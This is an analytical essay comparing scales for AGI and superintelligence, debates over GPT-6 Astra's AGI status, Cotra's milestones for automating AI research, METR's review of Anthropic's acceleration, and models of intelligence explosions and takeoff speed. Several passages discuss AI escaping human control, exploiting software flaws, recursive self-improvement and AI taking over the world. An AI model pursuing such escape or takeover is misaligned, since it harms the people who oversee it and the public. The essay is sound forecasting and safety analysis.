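A profile also shows a weak faculty that a combined score can hide. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a group that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, combines ten cognitive domains into a single score, with 100% as human level. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory was an especially serious weakness. If percentiles were averaged in the same way, a system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 5th in memory would average 89.6, but it would be a poor replacement for an employee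 who has to remember last month's meetings.

Nobody can yet draw a complete profile of a real system. Burnell and colleagues use hypothetical profiles as illustrations and report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported on a five-level scale of AI capability that OpenAI had shown its staff. Chatbots, the first level, can hold a conversation. Reasoners, the second, can solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. Agents can spend days acting on a user's behalf, and innovators can help to invent things. AI at the fifth level, called "organizations", can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second.

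This scale measures the kind of work that people can hand over to a machine. Each level covers a bigger piece of work, from an answer to an entire business. The scale is easy to understand and suits a company whose charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But the level names don't specify how well a system must perform, so one that finishes half of its assignments could count as a bad agent or as not yet an agent.

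The order is also doubtful. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps scientists make discoveries but doesn't carry out tasks on anyone's behalf. The order makes more sense for general-purpose systems, because a research project involves many steps and a system that can't carry them out won't make much progress.

Human-level AI has no obvious place on this scale. A reasoner already solves problems at a human level, but meeting the charter's definition would require doing most paid work, which seems closer to the fourth or fifth level.

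### Mukobi's Four Phases of AGI

The AI researcher Gabriel Mukobi wrote *Four Phases of AGI* in 2024, mainly for decision-makers without a technical background. He noticed that people who worry about jobs and people who worry about extinction often use "AGI" for very different systems. He separates those systems into phases and links each phase to a different set of risks.

Below-human AGI can do many kinds of tasks but is worse than people on average. Mukobi put the chatbots of 2024 in this phase, where the concerns are bias, false information, toxic language and help for fraudsters. Human-level AGI can do a wide range of the valuable tasks that people do, though not necessarily all of them. It could put people out of work, make society dependent on AI workers, and give enormous power to a company or government that uses it to double its workforce in a few weeks.

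Moderately superhuman AGI regularly does things that no human could have done. People might lose control of it but might still win a struggle for power against it. Superintelligent AGI, by definition, would win such a struggle, so the only protection is to avoid one by solving alignment before anyone deploys such a system.

Unlike most two-step accounts, *Four Phases of AGI* puts a phase between human-level AI and superintelligence, because outperforming one person falls far short of outperforming everyone. Large companies and governments alone employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of people. Mukobi also expects shortages of data, chips or electricity to prolong this middle phase, and he thinks there may still be time to prepare rules for it.

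He calls the phases blurry bands of varying width. One timetable he considered possible has below-human AGI from 2020 to 2025, human-level AGI until 2028, moderately superhuman AGI until 2035 and superintelligence after that. He also uses the bands to explain why people disagree about AI. People who think progress will stop below human level have reason to focus on bias and misuse, while those who expect it to stop at human level may see unemployment as the worst case.

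The weakness of the scheme is that Mukobi uses a different measure to mark the start of each phase: the range of tasks for human-level AGI, people's astonishment for the moderately superhuman phase, and the balance of power for superintelligence. The balance of power depends on people as well as machines. If governments and companies greatly improved their computer security, a system that had counted as superintelligent might drop back a phase without having changed.

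That is awkward for a measure of machine ability, but useful for policy. Mukobi uses "g(doom)" for the level of ability at which deploying a misaligned system would be disastrous. He wants developers to stay below that level while researchers find safety techniques that raise it.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median person and superintelligence above tens of thousands of coordinated experts. They name no level in between, where a system as good as human experts at everything would fall. Their continuum ends with "universal AI", a mathematically defined agent that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run it, but in principle more computing power allows closer approximations. Genewein and colleagues take this as a reason to think that machine intelligence has plenty of room above the human level.

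They compare superintelligence with groups of people because one AI system may consist of millions of copies working at once, and comparing it with a single person would require deciding whether the copies are one mind or many. They also consider a "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes if adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They prefer the comparison with groups, partly because people would still be needed to get the results they find worthwhile from such a system.

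Each scale that includes "superintelligence" defines it differently. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every individual human, Genewein and colleagues something like an entire research field, and Mukobi all of humanity. A laboratory could therefore truthfully announce superintelligence in Morris and colleagues' sense years before it had a system that could overpower a government.

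Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. The most familiar is scaling, in which developers keep increasing computing power, data and model size. High-quality text may run out later this decade, so models would have to learn increasingly from simulations and data they generate themselves. More computing power alone is also not enough for most hard problems. Even chess programs needed better search methods, because there are far too many possible games to check. But scaling could also mean running millions of human-level systems at many times human speed, and the group might qualify as superintelligent even though no member was smarter than a person.

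The next pathway is a change in the basic design of AI. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, and researchers are trying to give them lasting memory and the ability to keep learning. Genewein and colleagues treat such additions as an evolution of the current approach, and expect some to be necessary even for AGI. A real paradigm shift, such as a new architecture or brain-like hardware, would be more drastic and is close to impossible to forecast.

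Superintelligence could also come from many AGI systems working together. They might divide up work as employees do, or trade services in a market, and so solve problems that none could solve alone. Their hierarchy could be much flatter than a human company's, since an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. It is unknown whether near-identical models would gain as much from cooperation as people do, because human groups benefit from members who know different things.

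The last pathway is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three kinds by analogy with human evolution. In the "genetic" kind, AI systems write better code and designs for their successors. In the "memetic" kind, they produce proofs, tools and other data that later systems can learn from, much as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself. In the "cooperative" kind, specialization saves resources, which can be used to run more agents and specialize further. Progress along this pathway could accelerate dramatically or soon level off, and there is no historical case to help estimate which is more likely.

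These pathways can operate together, and progress on one can speed up the others. But they do little to establish where AGI begins, which was the part of the scale people were arguing about in September 2026.

### Placing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Once it has a goal, it can fill out forms, build websites, work in spreadsheets and install software largely on its own, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The most disputed evidence about its intelligence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. An AI agent starts in a game-like environment it has never seen, with no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments.

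The same Astra model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard test and 99.9% with a setup called a provider adapter. The standard test removes the model's internal reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face equal conditions. With the adapter, Astra kept its reasoning from one move to the next and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with rival models, but the higher one is better for comparing it with people, who remember what they have just tried. Burnell and colleagues had discussed this problem in March. They wrote that crediting a model with abilities that come from the software around it is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommended testing the whole system, because that is what people will use. Neither score makes Astra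 an AGI. According to Business Standard, ARC Prize itself has said that the result is not proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

Astra's place on the four scales has to be inferred from results like these, most of which come from OpenAI.

| Scale | Astra's likely place | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels | Emerging on a strict reading, Competent on a loose one | How many tasks count as "most" |
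| OpenAI's levels | Agent, with a partial claim to innovator | The kind of work it can take on |
| Mukobi's phases | Human-level | A wide range of valuable tasks is enough |
| The continuum from AGI to superintelligence | Short of AGI overall, but beyond it at many tasks | Median human ability at most cognitive tasks |

The Google DeepMind levels are hard to apply to Astra because its scores aren't percentiles. It got 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks, but that doesn't show how many skilled office workers it would beat. Morris and colleagues offer a shortcut, by which a system falls short of a level if it can't do tasks that people typically can. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written earlier in 2026, includes several candidates. Todd found that the models of the time were worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, finding their way around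 simple websites, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week.

Astra seems to have made real progress with websites and unfamiliar games, but the published results don't show that it can oversee a bathroom renovation or get better at a job over several months. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, so the strict reading is safer. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe today's models as "not yet general enough", even though their report mentions an AI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

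On OpenAI's scale, Astra is plainly an agent, though an unreliable one. It scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. This small discovery gives it some claim to the next level, innovator, so Astra may be doing some of the work of that level before it has become a reliable agent.

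Mukobi's definition of human-level AGI is the easiest to satisfy, and the date fits his timetable. Astra doesn't belong in the moderately superhuman phase, since human experts also find unknown flaws in software. But Mukobi named the ability to exploit such flaws as one reason people might lose control in that later phase. Astra raises this concern a phase early, so a regulator who waited for the whole system to become superhuman would act late.

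### The claim that AGI has arrived

At the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era." He thought people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI. OpenAI's written launch materials make no such formal claim.

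When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, Brockman replied that AGI is not a clearly defined threshold that anyone could measure mathematically, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Siegler concludes that Brockman was using the term for marketing. Blick objects that nobody can refute a claim about AGI as long as AGI is a feeling.

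Brockman pointed out that the same system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work, using the same software as people. That is good evidence of generality, which older AI systems lacked. It is much weaker evidence that the system meets OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most kinds of work. A system can do many kinds of work without meeting that standard, and none of the launch results settles whether this one meets it.

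The scales can't settle it either, because their designers disagree about how demanding OpenAI's definition is. Morris and colleagues match it to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Astra is far below that level on most tasks. *Four Phases of AGI* matches the same definition to human-level AGI, which Astra has probably reached.

Other people who say that AGI has arrived may mean something more modest. The consultancy Forrester, for example, has its own four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places AI at the first stage, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. Google DeepMind's levels also use the word "competent", but such a system would hardly count as general under them.

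The declaration had little practical effect. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI, but Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything. The declaration also did not lead to compulsory government checks. Constantin reports that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

The term "AGI" may still affect what people expect. Todd argues that calling today's systems AGI makes AGI sound less important than it is, because people will see that life is much the same and conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. He would rather talk about AI that can do a particular job, such as writing all of a company's code or doing AI research without human researchers.

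## Which milestones matter if AI does AI research?

Forecasters watch AI research more closely than any other job, because progress there could speed up further progress. This loop doesn't require the machine Good imagined, which surpassed people in every intellectual activity. A system that can't run a bathroom renovation could still speed up AI research a great deal. "Human-level AI" is therefore a poor warning sign, because the ability to speed up AI research could arrive well before or after a system's average ability reaches a person's.

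Long before GPT-6 Astra, people were arguing about whether AGI had arrived. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, rejected a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already qualified as AGI and called for clearer milestones. Cotra proposed some in April.

### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, looks at what would happen to output if one side of the workforce disappeared. Let $H$ be the share of output lost if people are removed, and $M$ the share lost if the AI systems are removed. The milestones are:

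- **Adequacy:** $H$ falls below 100% for the first time, so AI systems can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- **Parity:** $M$ exceeds $H$, so losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** $H$ becomes negative, so output would rise if people stopped taking part.

Farming hasn't reached even the first milestone. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines can't run a farm by themselves. Chess has reached the last milestone, since a human partner would only slow a chess program down. Cotra applies the three milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems, for a total of six milestones.

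An example with invented numbers shows how the two quantities behave. Suppose that a laboratory's researchers could make 50 units of progress a year without AI. Call this $P$, and let $A$ be what the AI systems could do alone and $B$ what both can do together. Then

$$H = 1 - \frac{A}{B}, \qquad M = 1 - \frac{P}{B}$$

| Invented stage | Together ($B$) | AI alone ($A$) | People alone ($P$) | $H$ | $M$ |
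|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Just past adequacy | 200 | 4 | 50 | 98% | 75% |
| Just past parity | 500 | 75 | 50 | 85% | 90% |
| Nearly full automation | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 20% | 95% |
| Supremacy | 2,500 | 2,625 | 50 | −5% | 98% |

In the first row, $H$ and $M$ add up to 150%. AI adds 50 units, but only when people are there to use it, so those units disappear whichever side leaves and both percentages include them. In general,

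$$H + M = 2 - \frac{A + P}{B}$$

which equals 100% only when the two sides produce exactly as much together as they would separately. When they help each other, the sum is higher. In the last row people get in the way, and it drops to 93%.

Since $B$ appears in both formulas, the parity condition that $M$ exceeds $H$ holds exactly when $A$ exceeds $P$, that is, when the AI systems alone would make more progress than the people alone. People can still be very valuable at that point. In the third row, losing them would cut the laboratory's output by 85%, and Cotra likewise expects people to remain better at many important subtasks when AI first reaches parity. Her earlier definition of "full automation" was stricter, requiring that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, as in the fourth row.

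Within each domain, the milestones have to come in this order. Output can't fall below zero, so $M$ can't exceed 100%, and AI can't reach parity until $H$ is below 100%. Supremacy implies parity as long as the AI systems are of any use. The order holds no matter how uneven their abilities are, because the definitions depend only on total output.

However, adequacy is almost impossible to observe. A laboratory in the second row would have to send its researchers home and give up 98% of its progress to find out that it had reached adequacy. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research to AI systems that could barely do it, so the milestone may pass unnoticed. In April she thought AI research had not reached it, because teams of agents working without people would probably get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, since tens of thousands of agents writing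 terrible code might still move the field forward a little over several years.

In the same Planned Obsolescence post, she expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, or roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031 counting from April 2026. The last step is short because, at parity, companies would in effect have millions of researchers where they now have thousands. Whether the resulting loop of AI improving AI would sustain itself is a separate question.

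Cotra expects the production milestones to follow from the research ones. AI systems that emerged from research supremacy could probably learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making chips, from far less data than today's models need. Reaching the production milestones would then mostly mean building enough machines and putting AI to work in enough places. At production supremacy, human involvement would hinder work toward any physical goal whose success an outsider could verify. Every country would depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

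This is the more doubtful half of the sequence. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a closely related milestone, AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra considers it nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss the limits of humanoid robots, companies' incentives and tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Tacit knowledge is a real difficulty for Cotra's view, because a model can't learn it by reading, and even a very fast learner needs time on a factory floor to pick it up.

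### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI research by skill. The first milestone is an automated coder, which fully automates coding. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which also has better judgment than people about which ideas and experiments are worth trying ("research taste"). The last is superintelligence, defined here as AI that far outdoes even the best humans.

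An automated coder could exist while $H$ was still 100%. If it wrote every line of code but couldn't choose a worthwhile experiment, research would stop when the people left. The two schemes differ because Cotra's measures how much a laboratory still depends on its staff, while the AI Futures Project's tracks which part of their work AI takes over first.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman coder, a superhuman researcher and superintelligence all arrive within months of one another in 2027. The project's December 2025 model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. Much of the change came because the project now expects AI research to speed up less before automation is complete.

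These dates are sensitive to the forecaster's assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and where Cotra works, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which reports that one parameter can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling of a model's time horizon comes more easily than the last. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model can complete half the time.

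A small change in that assumption can shift the forecast by years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an automated coder is twelve doublings away and the next doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, the wait is six years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is about three and a half years, and if each takes 10% more, it is nearly eleven. A few years of measurements can't easily distinguish these cases, especially when the time horizon itself is poorly defined, a problem raised in the METR note.

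The simpler model, which doesn't separate coding from research taste, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. People could still be indispensable at that point, unlike at Cotra's full automation, because the last 1% might include the decisions on which everything else depends. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, and describes the estimate as unstable.

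### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. AI companies hold most of the direct evidence and decide what to publish.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman set the deadlines for both goals in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Even the automated researcher would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 target without reaching adequacy. That target is also separate from the self-improvement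 threshold in OpenAI's safety rules.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. These figures include work that produced nothing useful. As eWeek puts it, they show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown too.

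Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed tasks assigned by researchers, excluding uncertain outcomes. The success rate generally rose between January and July. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. "Intern" seems a fair word for this, though readers have to trust the company's figures. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and assessed its own results.

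Eleven days later, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates pieces of AI research work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

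Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require Claude to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution alone. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in outside evaluators, but the published 26% was the company's own figure.

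The index doesn't measure $H$ or $M$. A person supervises all of the work that Claude leads, so the company might still come to a halt without people. If it did, a shortage of agents wouldn't be the reason, because Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes a comment by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. Such extrapolations depend on the curve chosen. Starting from 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 51% the following February, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches about 92%. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the remaining work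 is harder to automate.

### METR's check on Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and concluded that its case about automated research lacked adequate support. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, and the same objection applies to any scheme whose only milestone is full automation.

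METR then studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

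These figures allow a rough estimate of $M$. If the pace is $s$ times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then removing AI would cost

$$M \approx \frac{0.8\,(s-1)}{s}$$

With $s$ at 1.9, $M$ is about 38%. METR said the true acceleration might be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, which would make $M$ about 18% or 53%. The old pace already included some help from AI, so these estimates are probably low. They also assume that progress on an index is a good measure of research output.

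Employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of the whole company, $M$ would be 92%. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

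The amount of code is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

In a simple model where code and everything else contribute equally, research output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times as much research. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is equivalent to only a fourfold one, and research output only doubles. The gain would be smaller still if the extra code was worse.

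The AI Futures Project had pushed its dates back partly because it expected less acceleration before full automation. METR's finding is evidence against that revision, since Anthropic's pace seems to have nearly doubled while people still directed the work. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. But the evidence comes from one company and mostly concerns tasks that a computer can grade. In Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR warns that progress on messier tasks may be slower, and that the latest figure could look bigger if earlier progress was understated.

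Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the report harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR was still free to criticize Anthropic, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports its view that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

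### Two unpublished papers

None of this shows what AI systems could do alone. METR found that they were speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Estimating $H$ requires removing people from the research, which Kirgis and colleagues did on a small scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

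Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. Unlike most benchmarks, this "shadow evaluation" isn't limited to narrow tasks with answers that a computer can check. It also avoids sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who are overworked and often inconsistent.

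The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

This fits the AI Futures Project's sequence, in which AI masters engineering before research taste. That order also helps explain why AI systems do so much better on other tests. On CORE-Bench, they have to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, but in each case someone had already chosen the question and found the answer.

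Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also answered the questions themselves, which could have made them harsh on a different approach. Six days is a short time for open-ended research, so the agents' failure doesn't rule out the slow, wasteful progress that Cotra had in mind when she said adequacy might already have arrived. The models tested are no longer the best available. Repeating the test every few months, with newer models, more papers and longer deadlines, would give researchers a fair chance of noticing adequacy when it comes.

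## How much time would there be between stages?

Repeating a test every few months can reveal a milestone only if the stages around it last longer than that. A stage that lasts ten years gives people time to make mistakes, study them and pass laws, but one that lasts a few weeks may be over before anyone has agreed on what happened. METR needed 11 weeks to study the pace of research at one company. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates within the year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual schedule, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organization RAND.

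### The simplest model

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed, so that progress has to come from better software. Let $A$ be the level of the software, and let $R$ be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The model makes two assumptions:

$$A = c\,R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kA$$

Software improves as research accumulates, and $r$ measures how well the research pays off. Better software also means proportionally more automated research each month. (This $r$ is not the ratio between successive gains that illustrated Good's argument earlier.) The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

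1. For $A$ to double, $R$ must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. If $r$ is 0.5, for example, total effort has to quadruple.
2. Each doubling therefore starts from $2^{1/r}$ times as much accumulated effort as the one before, and needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort.
3. The software is also twice as good at each corresponding point, so the AI systems supply effort twice as fast.

Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the ratio between one doubling time and the next:

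$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| $r$ | First three doublings | First five together | Next five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | 15.5 years | Almost 500 years |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | About 6, 4.2 and 3 months | 17 months | 3 months |

If each stage covered five doublings, which make the software 32 times better, one stage could last 17 months and the next three months, or one could last 15 years and the next five centuries, depending on $r$. The length of one stage is therefore a poor guide to the length of the next.

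With $r$ at 2, the doubling times add up to about 20 months however many doublings there are, so the model predicts infinite progress before the end of the second year, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before then, but nobody knows where the bend would come.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent attempt to put real numbers into a model of this kind. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their version, doubling research effort can more than double the pace of progress or less than double it. They use estimates of $r$ from three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average estimates, each doubling takes 76% as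 long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

In the simpler formula, with the same average $r$ of about 1.4, each doubling would still take 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years. So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

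The estimates of $r$ are also very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

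### Chips, experiments and physical limits

The model includes only research effort as an input to software progress, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. If 20 million researchers had to share the experimental computing that a few thousand use now, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments.

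Whether this would stop an acceleration depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, the limit is much looser. Some improvements also help only very large models, so better algorithms would eventually be of little use without the chips to run those models.

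Experiments take time as well. Large training runs can last three months or more, and three months is the length of the third doubling when $r$ is 2. If every doubling needed a new run of that length, no doubling could take less than three months. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though it's unclear how much this can help.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an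 agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. By this analogy, agents may make the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

Physical limits on computation will eventually push $r$ below 1. But even if software could become only a thousand times better than it is today, there would still be room for two of the 32-fold stages in the table.

### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

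The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view a testable form in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at a growth rate of 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest world economic growth in history.

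He expects it because people will build and sell weaker versions of a powerful technology first. Before any AI is excellent at improving itself, companies will already be using a mediocre self-improver to speed up their research. Each new system then arrives in a world that earlier systems have changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for an abrupt transition in his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He wrote that when a system's improvements make it better at improving itself, progress should either stall or accelerate explosively. Steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also points out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon, so a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't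 selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to leave a large gain unexploited.

The simple model supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Progress stays steady only if $r$ is exactly 1, and there's no reason to expect that. But a process that eventually explodes can still speed up slowly at first. On Chan and colleagues' figures, people would see progress speed up for more than a year before it was ten times as fast. An abrupt takeoff would need something more, such as a single discovery worth many doublings.

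Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what to measure. In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep powerful AI out of most of the economy until very late. World output might then grow at its usual rate even if AI had been improving gradually for years, in which case the takeoff would count as abrupt on Christiano's test.

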